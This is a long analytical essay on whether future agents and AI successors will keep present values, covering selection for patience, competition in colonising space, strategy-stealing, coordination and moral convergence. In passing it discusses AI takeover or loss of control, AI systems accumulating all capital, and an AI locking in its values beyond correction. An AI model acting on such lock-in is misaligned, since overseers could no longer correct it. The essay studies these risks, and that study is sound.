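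To support the second premise, Christiano first suggests that people reason about the distant future in a more socially admirable way than about their own lives, even when nobody is holding them to account. They usually want their values to improve with reflection. People who care most about their own nation or family still have some sense of fairness, and rarely want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. He also thinks people's concern tends to widen once they have met their basic needs.

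This may be true of most people but a poor guide to those whom selection favours. These are people who give up consumption, comfort or power today to influence the year 3000, and they could easily be more extreme than the average person, who can hold kind opinions about that year without giving up anything.

Crawford considers several further answers on Christiano's behalf. One is that moderate long-term values are more appealing. The idea of thinking carefully about how to do the most good for everyone attracts people who would find an openly fanatical ideology hard to accept. Crawford replies that this may be true in peaceful and prosperous times, but that fear and uncertainty help fanatics, who offer a simple story, a strong group identity and a sense of urgency, and are good at keeping recruits. He cites the Crusades, Nazism and Maoism.

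His examples show that fanaticism can spread fast, but some also show that it can collapse. Nazi Germany soon provoked a coalition that destroyed it. Over many centuries, making fewer enemies could help a movement more than recruiting quickly. This would be much less reassuring if a fanatical movement could make its rule permanent at the height of its power, because it would then need to win only once.

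Crawford also considers the answer that, even if fanatics become numerous, moderates may have more influence per person because they compromise, cooperate well and have more accurate beliefs. Crawford replies that fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly and silence dissent, so a small group of them can be very dangerous. The economic results give Christiano some support, since accurate beliefs help traders survive. But those results assume that everyone obeys the rules of the market, and ruthless people break them.

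Moderates might also have better technology. Crawford grants that aligned long-term thinkers may now be closer to the forefront of technology, including AI, but he doubts this will last. Fanatics can adopt new technology, or new fanatical groups can form among the people who develop it, and they may hesitate less about using it in radical ways.

The last answer is that the aligned could lock in their values before the fanatics outnumber them. In the table, their best moment would be around step 8, when they have 20% of the population but the fanatics already have nearly half. If the aligned acted by step 5, they would still slightly outnumber the fanatics but would make up only a tenth of the population. Crawford objects that they would also have to act before anyone else and be right about which values to lock in.

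### Caution and irreversible acts

Crawford doubts that, even without fanatics, people who care about the future will have the most influence over it. He thinks that people with aligned values are unusually reluctant to do anything drastic. They take seriously how much is at stake, since an act might ruin the next million years. They also know how little they can predict, and they aren't sure they would still hold their present values after more thought.

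Christiano could reply that short-sighted people won't try to shape the distant future because they have no wish to. Crawford answers that they can do it by accident. A politician might rewrite a constitution to stay in office for ten more years, and the new constitution might last for centuries. Crawford's own example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The general point doesn't depend on this example, which is a rather weak case of lasting change because President Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, although Trump then withdrew again.

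It also applies more to some of Christiano's examples than to others. A cautious investor can gain share every year without doing anything drastic, by leaving the money in an index fund. Their doubts about the future may even be a reason to wait, whereas in politics waiting often means letting someone else decide.

But the investor's strategy works only if no short-sighted competitor wins an irreversible victory first, which Christiano concedes is possible. In the first example, the thrifty group needs 225 years to own half of all wealth. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that some short-sighted person or government permanently ends the process, the thrifty group has only a 32% chance of getting that far. At 1% a year, its chance is about 10%.

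### Taxes and confiscation

Patient people also need the law to protect their wealth for a very long time, and governments will be increasingly tempted to tax it. In the first example, an annual tax of about 2% on the thrifty group's wealth would cancel its advantage. Taxing both groups at the same rate would leave that advantage intact, so the tax would have to fall more heavily on large or fast-growing fortunes. A government that seized 87% of the thrifty group's wealth once a century, and left the spenders alone, would have the same effect as the 2% annual tax.

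*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* reports Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies already outlaw investing charitable money for the very long term instead of spending it. The United States has a looser restriction, which requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel say that foundations can largely get around this rule, and think it will have little effect if automation raises returns far above 5%. At a return of 50%, for example, an ordinary investor who spends a fifth of their income spends 10% of their wealth each year, so the wealth of a foundation that spends 5% would still grow faster than theirs.

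Trammell and Patel propose stronger measures, including a steeply progressive tax on capital and a minimum rate of spending for individuals. They admit that countries would have to cooperate on a capital tax, because owners can move their investments to wherever taxes are low. If governments did manage to cap inequality, Trammell and Patel think the future might belong to the people with the most children. Selection would then favour people who want large families, whether or not they care about the distant future, and Christiano's example from demographics would matter more than his example from finance.

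The record of old endowments is discouraging for patient savers. According to *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, most charities that disappeared didn't close on a date their founders had planned. The post attributes their disappearance to courts that refuse to enforce the wishes of the dead, breakdowns in property rights, and economic change that destroys old sources of wealth. Machines that never die might avoid some of these problems, but they would still depend on courts and governments, or on their own ability to defend their property.

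*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, makes this objection most forcefully. It accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but one unstated assumption is that everyone will keep respecting private property at any scale, even when someone claims to own a galaxy. *Dos Capital* expects voters to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they keep control of government. If they lose control, it expects whoever has taken power to decide who owns what. Centuries of careful saving would not guarantee lasting wealth in either case.

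The post also argues that the patient savers may not be human. It predicts that if AI systems can own property, they will end up with all the capital, since the best returns would go to systems instructed to earn them. Selection for patience would then spread whatever values those systems had, and even a human family that spent only 1% of its wealth a year could be impatient by comparison.

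## Does competition remove values that are costly to hold?

A patient group with secure property can still end up with a smaller share of resources if it spends some of them on what it values during the competition. Suppose two communities of digital minds start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its income on music and on caring for members who can no longer work, so it grows by 9%. Even if nobody attacks the second community or changes its values, it has 29% of the combined resources after 100 years and 1% after 500.

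Art, leisure and other people's welfare all use resources that could have gone to growth, so agents who spend nothing on them grow faster than those who do. Carlsmith compares this competition to an intense job that allows staff just enough holiday to keep them working. If the competition is fierce enough, he suggests, it might eliminate even consciousness. Step 3 of the majority-similarity argument, on competition, could then fail even if every successor copied its maker's values perfectly.

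### Farming as a precedent

Assadi uses the spread of farming to show that competition can change the world in ways nobody chose. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. A band that preferred hunting could keep hunting only until farmers wanted its land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

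This is good evidence that competition can override what people want, but weaker evidence that it removes their values. Early farmers presumably still cared about their children and disliked being hungry. The long-run result also looks better than the early one. As Assadi notes, most people alive today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly everyone before them, and nobody designed the societies they descend from.

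### Minds shaped by their work

Digital minds could evolve much faster than farming societies, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and modify the rest. Assadi suggests that such minds might concentrate better, care more about their work, and either enjoy it more or become more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear raised output equally, competition wouldn't favour either, though the difference would matter a great deal to the minds.

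Future agents might also lose whatever no longer helped them compete, as whales lost their feet. Assadi takes his most extreme example from Bostrom, who also wrote about such futures in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If conscious experience were useless in economic competition, digital minds might lose it, and the economy could go on producing spaceships and scientific discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

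Whether this could happen depends partly on whether consciousness is a separate feature that a mind can do without. If consciousness uses 1% of a mind's computing power and doesn't help the mind do its work, competition will tend to remove it. But if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, a competitive economy would be full of conscious minds. Carlsmith considers this an open question.

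Carlsmith is less hopeful about some other values. Pleasure might survive if it comes with getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to believe. Competition might reward cooperation, but people who cooperate with useful partners aren't always kind to the weak. Some people hope that whatever works well will also be beautiful, but he gives missiles as a counterexample.

A highly competitive world might at least be varied, with many ways of life that keep adapting to each other, as in an ecosystem. Carlsmith compares judging such a world to judging nature, which has good and bad sides. He still thinks the chance that unlimited competition would be terrible is too serious for people to simply let it happen.

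### A race through space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives the most detailed model of this kind of selection. Colonists send ships, which Hanson calls seeds, to places with resources, such as stars. Each seed that arrives grows into a colony and launches more seeds. The first to arrive at a place keeps its resources, since property rights are hard to enforce where nobody has been yet. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

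Success in this race depends on average speed, including stops. For example, if a seed travels 100 light-years at half the speed of light, and its colony then needs 50 years to grow, the colonists advance 100 light-years every 250 years. Colonists who stay one extra year at each star, just to enjoy it, need 251 years. After 1,000 stops they are 1,000 years behind, and others have taken the stars ahead of them.

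Hanson shows that the colonists at the front eventually have nothing to spare. Suppose each colony can launch 1,000 seeds, and two of them survive to found new colonies. The number of colonies then doubles every generation. Some colonists could launch fewer seeds a little earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. Others could then overtake them in the same way. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives.

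Selection also strongly favors tougher seeds. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year, halving that rate turns a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the trip into a one-in-a-million chance. A colony at the front would do as well with a million of the tougher seeds as with a trillion ordinary ones, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times the resources on each tougher seed.

These colonists are extremely patient. In the simplest version of the model, they have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave. This fits Christiano's claim that selection favours patience. But it gives altruists little reason for optimism, because Hanson expects colonists at the front to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

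Hanson compares the colonists' expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations, so they ignore resources that take too long to pay off. Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago, which would explain why astronomers see so many unused resources. For example, a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. But an empty galaxy would look the same, and Hanson accepts that these observations aren't puzzling if colonising civilisations are extremely rare.

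Costly values might survive on the resources that the first wave of colonists leaves behind. Hanson says that slower waves, with quite different preferences, might follow and use these leftovers. A civilisation that wanted to live around one star for billions of years could do well on starlight that was of no use to the first wave. Hanson describes his neglect of slower waves as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. The model therefore gives a strong reason to expect ruthless values at the front, but a much weaker reason to expect them everywhere else.

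### Competing first and spending later

An agent that cares about the distant future can compete for stars as hard as any other agent and postpone its other aims until the competition is over. Assadi writes that the earliest argument of this kind he knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012, and that Christiano developed it the following year.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because their probes need to carry only one extra instruction, to create good lives later.

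A probe that can cross space and build copies of itself needs a huge amount of technical information. Shulman estimates that the extra instruction might increase that amount by a billionth. Because engines, shielding and other equipment weigh far more than the data, he thinks the extra load might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter much more.

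How much space the Eudaimonians keep depends heavily on the size of their speed penalty. Suppose the civilisations start 10 light-years apart, have no other rivals, and can send probes past occupied stars. If the Eudaimonians are even slightly slower, the Locusts will eventually surround them, leaving them a ball of space whose radius is roughly the starting distance divided by twice the speed penalty. The table assumes that probes can travel up to 10 billion light-years.

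| Eudaimonians' speed penalty | Radius of the space they keep if the race never ends | Their share of reachable space |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 5 million light-years | practically 0 |
| One in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 13% |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | almost 50% |

The colonists who stayed one extra year at each star face a penalty of about 0.4%, which would leave them with a ball of space about 1,250 light-years in radius. So even a short delay at every stop is too long for the Eudaimonians. Shulman's argument works only if they postpone almost everything they care about until the race is nearly over.

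It also depends on the race ending. In an endless universe, a penalty of one in a trillion would eventually leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing. But because our universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years. As unclaimed galaxies run out, wasting resources to travel faster becomes less useful, and the Eudaimonians can start to spend what they have. Even then, Shulman notes, an equal split with the Locusts might be only half as good as having everything.

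Christiano later called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Roughly, the assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian, who tries to maximize happiness, and a machine that tries to maximize paper clips. They differ only in how they finally use the resources they win.

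This works best for values that can be acted on later. For someone who wants as much happiness as possible over all time, happiness in a billion years is as good as happiness today. The community that looks after members who can't work cannot delay this, because those members need care now. If the probes or their builders can suffer, the race could also cause a great deal of suffering before anyone starts creating good lives.

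### When copying a rival doesn't work

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One arises when both sides would benefit from an agreement, though it may be hard to reach or enforce. In an arms race, for example, both sides might prefer to have fewer weapons. Similarly, a utilitarian and a paper-clip maker would both prefer not to burn galaxies in a race, because each has a use for them.

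The utilitarian can't offer locusts anything in exchange for stopping, because their goal is to consume resources as fast as possible. In Carlsmith's example, they might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If the utilitarian refuses to do the same, it falls behind, but keeping up means destroying what it was trying to win. For example, if each side claimed half of all galaxies and burned 90% of its share along the way, the utilitarian would have only 5% of the total left to use.

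Shulman answers that burning galaxies would make sense only while it gained more resources than it used up, which would happen less often as the frontier filled. Carlsmith, who isn't an expert on the physics, doesn't claim to know whether burning a galaxy would make anyone faster. The disagreement depends on how much speed an agent could gain by wasting resources, and nobody knows how much that is.

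Some of his other examples don't depend on Locusts:

- **Limits on methods:** An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that wins by doing so.
- **Harmful strategies:** The most competitive way to run a society might involve exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too little evidence about all possible political systems.
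- **Things to protect:** An agent that cares about human bodies has to keep them safe, while its rival may have nothing so fragile to defend.
- **Value drift:** An agent that doesn't mind if its successors want something else saves the cost of checking them.
- **Persuasion:** Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.
- **Reflection:** An agent that stops to ask whether its plan is wrong loses time to one that never asks.

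Time for reflection would matter most in a race to launch the first probes. A reader commenting on the transcript points out that such a race would disadvantage people who want to think longer.

The same reader raises a different problem, which is that destruction might take few resources. One speculative possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes into a more stable state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If a small group could trigger this, having the same weapon wouldn't protect anyone else. Other civilisations would have to stop every such group, and deterrence might not work on one that wanted destruction more than its own survival.

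These examples show that copying rivals will sometimes fail, but not how often. Carlsmith concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick whichever rival has an advantage over good values. A cruel rival might also have strict rules to follow or fragile creatures to protect. Advantages depend on circumstances too, and Carlsmith gives the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

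He thinks there is still a general pressure toward Locusts. Money, power and growth help with almost any aim, so an agent that starts to want them for their own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants them only as a means. Locusts could arise this way without anyone designing them. For example, a company might begin by growing in order to treat more patients, then reward managers who deliver growth, and eventually pursue growth for its own sake.

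### Losing jobs without losing influence

Carlsmith is confident that biological humans won't be able to compete as workers once AI is advanced enough. He doesn't think this alone means that human values will lose. When a parent hires a security guard, the parent's love for their children still determines what the guard protects. Similarly, AI systems might do all the work, earn money and fight wars for people who decide what to do with the proceeds.

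*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose influence little by little even without an AI takeover. Carlsmith thinks worries of this kind are clearest when understood as worries that some values put people at a disadvantage in competition, even when their AI systems do what they want. On that view, losing jobs to machines is a problem for human values mainly if people also lose the resources and authority to direct the machines, or if their aims slow the machines down.

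That may be too optimistic about how cleanly work can be separated from values. Workers today can strike or refuse orders, so their values have some influence even when they own very little. Replacing them with AI workers that always obey their owners would remove this influence. Carlsmith himself calls the picture of human values directing an army of AI workers weird, and doubts that values are so separate from the ability to pursue them.

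### What could stop the competition

If copying rivals isn't enough, people could try to limit the competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources.

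Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that help individual competitors but harm everyone in the long run. Human societies have grown from small bands to vast states, which is some reason to expect a world government, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country that now has 15% to perhaps 95%. But a world government would also have to last. One that collapsed after a million years would have been in control for only a small part of the time left for life on Earth.

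Separate powers can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Countries find this harder because an agreement can change their relative power. If two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might then use its new resources to demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke the deal, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

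Joint engineering creates its own opportunities to cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked people to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked legitimate but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Some people expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's, they may learn little more from each other's code than people now learn from each other's brain scans.

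Defence works differently, because a group that can protect itself doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farming societies couldn't reach them until ships improved. Even a poor country can be hard to conquer. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

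Shulman's plan also depends on whether defenders have the advantage. After the race, the Eudaimonians have to turn factories and fuel into good lives, while the Locusts can keep building weapons. If a small force can hold a galaxy against a much larger one, the Eudaimonians can safely put their other resources to that use. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians may never be able to stop arming. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident that defence wins in space, and finds their confidence surprising. The reader who raised vacuum decay puts the probability that defence wins at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that Locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%.

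### The price of control

Limiting competition could require severe controls. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with Locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power. He compares such a policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A government that blocked every future rival might also block anything better than itself.

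The result could also be a harmful lock-in. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable, partly because its citizens would have no freer country to compare it with. Such a state could harm people much more than the competition would have.

Carlsmith nonetheless concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves Locust-like values. The case for control is strongest if only a few kinds of values are dangerous, because a government could ban those and leave everyone else alone. It is weaker if the pressure comes from ordinary companies and states that slowly come to value growth for its own sake, since controlling them would mean controlling almost everyone.

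### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns his three conditions into a rough calculation. He assumes that if none of them holds, an evolutionary future is certain. Its probability must then be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't give numbers. As an illustration, suppose each of these probabilities is 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI before this can happen, the figure falls to 10%.

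To put the probability below 1%, someone would need to be about 78% confident that each condition holds, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Near-certainty about one of them would also be enough. Assadi's main point is that dismissing the possibility requires quite specific and confident beliefs.

The 12.5% figure assumes that an evolutionary future occurs if, and only if, all three conditions are absent. But competition might stay weak for other reasons, for example if rivals happened to want similar things. If an evolutionary future had only a 60% chance of occurring when all three conditions were absent, the probability would fall to 7.5%. A world government might also exist but fail to control competition, which would raise the probability.

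An evolutionary future could still be good. Assadi argues only that it could fall far short of the best possible future, because what helps an agent compete differs from what is good. So 12.5% isn't an estimate of the chance that competition removes our values.

### How long the pressure lasts

A value that slightly slows its holders' growth can survive or disappear depending on how long competition continues. The community that spent a tenth of its income on music and care was down to 1% of resources after 500 years. If its growth had lagged by a millionth a year, the same decline would have taken about 4.6 million years. Values that slow growth very little could therefore survive a long period of competition if it eventually ended, while those that slow it much more might disappear within a few centuries.

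Recent history may make competitive pressure look weaker than it is. Countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi points out that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he considers generally less safe. Countries can keep such practices partly because most people now live far above subsistence. If wealth eventually stops growing while the population keeps rising, people may again have little to spare beyond what they need to survive.

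Technology has also changed too fast for competition to remove less successful practices. A country with the best institutions for the age of steam had only a few generations to benefit before oil and electricity changed which institutions worked best. If invention eventually slows down, the same practices could stay advantageous for thousands of years, long enough for selection to eliminate the alternatives.

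Once space colonists have claimed every galaxy they can reach, speed will no longer win them anything new. But they can still fight over what others hold, and Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will take tens of billions of years to put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Until then, colonists whose values take resources to act on will need defences good enough to leave some resources for those values.

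## Could agents reach the same values by reflection?

Two people can get the same answer to a sum without either having taught the other. If questions about what to value are even somewhat like sums, agents could come to share values by thinking those questions through, regardless of who made the agents. This reflective convergence would lead to agreement without the inheritance of values that the majority-similarity argument relies on.

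Reflection could also restore shared values after they have been lost, which inheritance can't do. A lineage whose values had drifted for a million years might come back into agreement with us once it started to reflect. So might colonists whom competition had made ruthless, or AI systems whose training went wrong. Even aliens who share no ancestor with us could come to agree with us.

Even if we and future agents would all reach the same values after enough thought, those might not be the values we hold now. Someone who wants above all to find out what is right could welcome the change, but someone devoted to a particular religion might see it as a loss, however good the reasoning.

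Convergence would also make competition easier to control. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to educate the public by handing out political literature. They won't work together, but two socialists would, and could hand out more for the same money. If reflection gave rivals a common aim early enough, they would have much less reason to race each other, which would support step 3.

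### Three reasons to expect agreement

One reason Assadi gives is that people may disagree mostly about facts. A socialist and a conservative may both want the poor to prosper and differ only over which policies would achieve it. Better social science could then lead them to agree. If both accepted the same forecast of what every policy would do, many of their disputes would end. But if the forecast showed that a tax cut would make everyone slightly richer and society much less equal, they could both believe it and still vote differently.

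Another reason comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If people can discover those facts, they might come to agree about morality for the same reason they will probably come to agree about physics. Assadi calls this realist moral convergence.

Subjectivist convergence does not require such facts. Subjectivists think that what is good depends on people's own attitudes, or perhaps on the attitudes they would have after correcting their mistakes and thinking for longer, which philosophers call idealisation. Human brains are much alike, so idealised human values might be too. Assadi considers this possible but less likely than convergence under realism. There may be many ways to idealise values and no correct one, and people who start from different values may get different results even with the same method.

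If values converge because agents discover moral facts, the convergence could include machines and aliens, since the facts would be the same for them as for us and any agent able to discover them might come to agree. Convergence that comes from a shared psychology gives no reason to expect agreement from minds that lack that psychology.

The history of philosophy is discouraging for both. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) draws on Nietzsche's observation that two thousand years of moral philosophy had produced no rational consensus on any substantive foundational claim. Philosophers still dispute whether an act is right because of the reasons behind it or because of its consequences. Carelessness is a poor explanation for their disagreement, since reflecting on such questions is their profession.

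In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom suggests that the human brain may be bad at philosophy, and compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. This would explain why philosophers haven't agreed. But it gives no positive reason to think that better minds would agree, since they might just defend their different views more skilfully.

### What full convergence would require

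Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* sets a demanding standard, which it calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Most people with power would have to accurately understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to bring such a future about. The standard would not be met if they agreed on mistaken values, or if they knew what was good but lacked the motivation to pursue it.

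Agents must also want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she can do. She has this motive only if she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. People who lack the motive have no reason to act on whatever conclusions they reach by reflection.

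If full convergence were nearly certain, it would hardly matter who held power, because even a global dictator would eventually work out what was good and pursue it. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of the essay's drafts believed this, but the essay argues against it.

The standard is strict because Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Agents who nearly agreed could therefore still miss most of it. A reader who thinks many kinds of future would be very good can accept the same evidence and be more hopeful, because rough agreement would be enough.

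### Agreement about means

People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought points out that these things are useful for almost any aim (a monk and a racing driver both want a healthy heart), so this agreement may not mean that their values are beginning to converge.

Suppose one member of a poor town's council thinks that only pleasure matters in the end, and another thinks that what matters is whether people get what they want, even if they don't enjoy it. For years they vote together for clean water, a clinic and a school. If everything they both want costs 10 units, they agree on how to spend all of a budget of 10, a tenth of a budget of 100, and a thousandth of a budget of 10,000.

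Suppose each of them now has a say over a galaxy in which nobody is ill or poor. The first wants to fill it with minds in constant bliss, which may have hardly any wishes left. The second wants minds with difficult ambitions that come true, such as finishing a cathedral that takes 1,000 years to build. Each thinks the other's plan would waste most of the galaxy. Neither has changed their values since they sat on the council, where a survey would have found that they agreed about nearly everything.

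Social pressure can also produce agreement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it is little evidence of what they would have concluded through free reflection, and agreement that depends on pressure may not last once the pressure ends.

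Forethought adds that people have reflected very little so far, so their values could still diverge much further. Two walkers who start at the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Advanced technology would allow more divergence, because people could redesign their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different personalities.

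This comparison assumes that the walkers choose their directions at least partly at random. Two surveyors who start with different guesses about a mountain's height will move toward the same answer as they keep measuring, because the mountain has a height. Whether more reflection would bring people's values together or drive them apart similarly depends on whether there are facts about values to discover. The comparison does show that having similar values at the start is poor evidence that people will still have similar values after reflection.

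### Moral progress as evidence

Most countries have abolished slavery and many have become democracies. If people made these changes because they had become wiser, further progress might follow. Forethought replies that we judge the past by values we inherited from it, so the changes would look like progress to us even if people had not become wiser.

Forethought also offers explanations that don't involve wisdom. Liberal values might have succeeded by luck, and if China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Liberal values might also suit economies that depend on educated workers, and lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. Or countries might have become more alike because similar values make trade easier and war less likely. If any of these explanations is right, we shouldn't expect moral progress to continue.

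The record also looks less impressive from some moral views. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, might regret the move to smaller families. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion people would now live there. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

Forethought's last objection is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if past progress was real. Much of that progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, and people who will never exist can't object to being left out. The same method would not work in these cases, which could involve most of the minds in the future.

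### Reflection with better advisers

AI could give people far more opportunity to reflect. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of themselves that think for millions of years from different starting points. It expects AI to remove many factual and logical errors, and thinks this gives some real support to the case for convergence.

But people might not want open-ended advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans are misguided. Similarly, someone could ask an AI system to reason only within their own religion.

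Others might hear the conclusion and ignore it. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers instead, but they will probably still buy the present. *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen* (Buhler, 2023) quotes Tomasik as writing that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but wouldn't feel obliged to obey it. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* expresses doubt that even people who claim to care about objective morality really do.

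An AI system could explain its reasoning, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Great wealth might make people more willing to act on moral conclusions. A person's tenth house benefits them much less than their first, so people who already own everything they can use might spend the rest of their wealth on others. Forethought accepts part of this argument. It expects most resources to go towards the desires that are slowest to be satisfied, but these could be selfish. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to have ever more shrines to themselves.

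Today's billionaires give away a small share of what their wealth could earn, which is some evidence against the optimistic view. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. As Forethought says, this is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

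Forethought's main argument is that full convergence is doubtful both if moral realism is true and if it is false. If there are moral facts, nothing guarantees that people will like them, and Forethought expects most people to find them strange or even alien. Future people might then agree about what is right without wanting to do it.

Philosophers disagree about how moral belief affects motivation. Internalists think believing an act is wrong always makes a person at least somewhat less inclined to do it. If so, people who suspect that the moral truth would be demanding have a reason not to find out, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. In that case, everyone might learn the moral truth without changing how they act.

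If there are no moral facts, the good is closer to what people already want, but different people have little reason to end up with the same view of it. Even two people who both decided that only pleasure matters would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. They would also need to agree on how to reflect, including how far to let an argument take them from their original intuitions. Forethought says that expecting shared human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

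Both halves of the argument can be disputed. The first relies on a guess that moral truth is strange. If the truth is mainly that suffering is bad and happiness is good, most people are already somewhat motivated by it. The second assumes that small differences in values would make the outcome much worse. Two people might agree after reflection that nobody should suffer, and disagree only about which joys are best. Forethought would not count this as convergence, but many readers would find it reassuring.

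Buhler reaches a similar conclusion by listing seven things that must all happen before a civilisation acts on moral truth:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
3. The civilisation finds something that it takes to be the truth.
4. It accepts this, however counterintuitive it is.
5. What it found really is the truth.
6. It succeeds in acting on it.
7. It never drifts away from it.

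He doesn't give probabilities. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be about a 21% chance that all seven hold. To raise that to 50%, each condition would need about a 91% chance.

A commenter on Buhler's post objects that a civilisation could fail some of these tests and still be influenced by moral truth. The commenter thinks that humans fail the last four, yet that moral facts sometimes affect what they do. On this view, 21% would be the chance of perfect and permanent obedience, and the chance of some influence could be much higher.

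### What could happen first

Even if reflection would eventually lead people to the same values, something might prevent them from acting on those values. Forethought calls such obstacles blockers. Humanity might go extinct, or competition might shape the future regardless of what people want. False beliefs might spread better than true ones, and some might convert nearly everyone who considers them and then make them less likely to change their minds again. An early lock-in might also leave later people unable to reach a very good future even if they tried. Forethought adds that there may be blockers nobody has thought of.

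If an AI system locked in its values, that would support step 2 of the majority-similarity argument, but it would also mean that no argument could change those values. So an optimist can't count on both goal preservation and reflective convergence, unless the preserved values include a wish to reflect and to act on the result.

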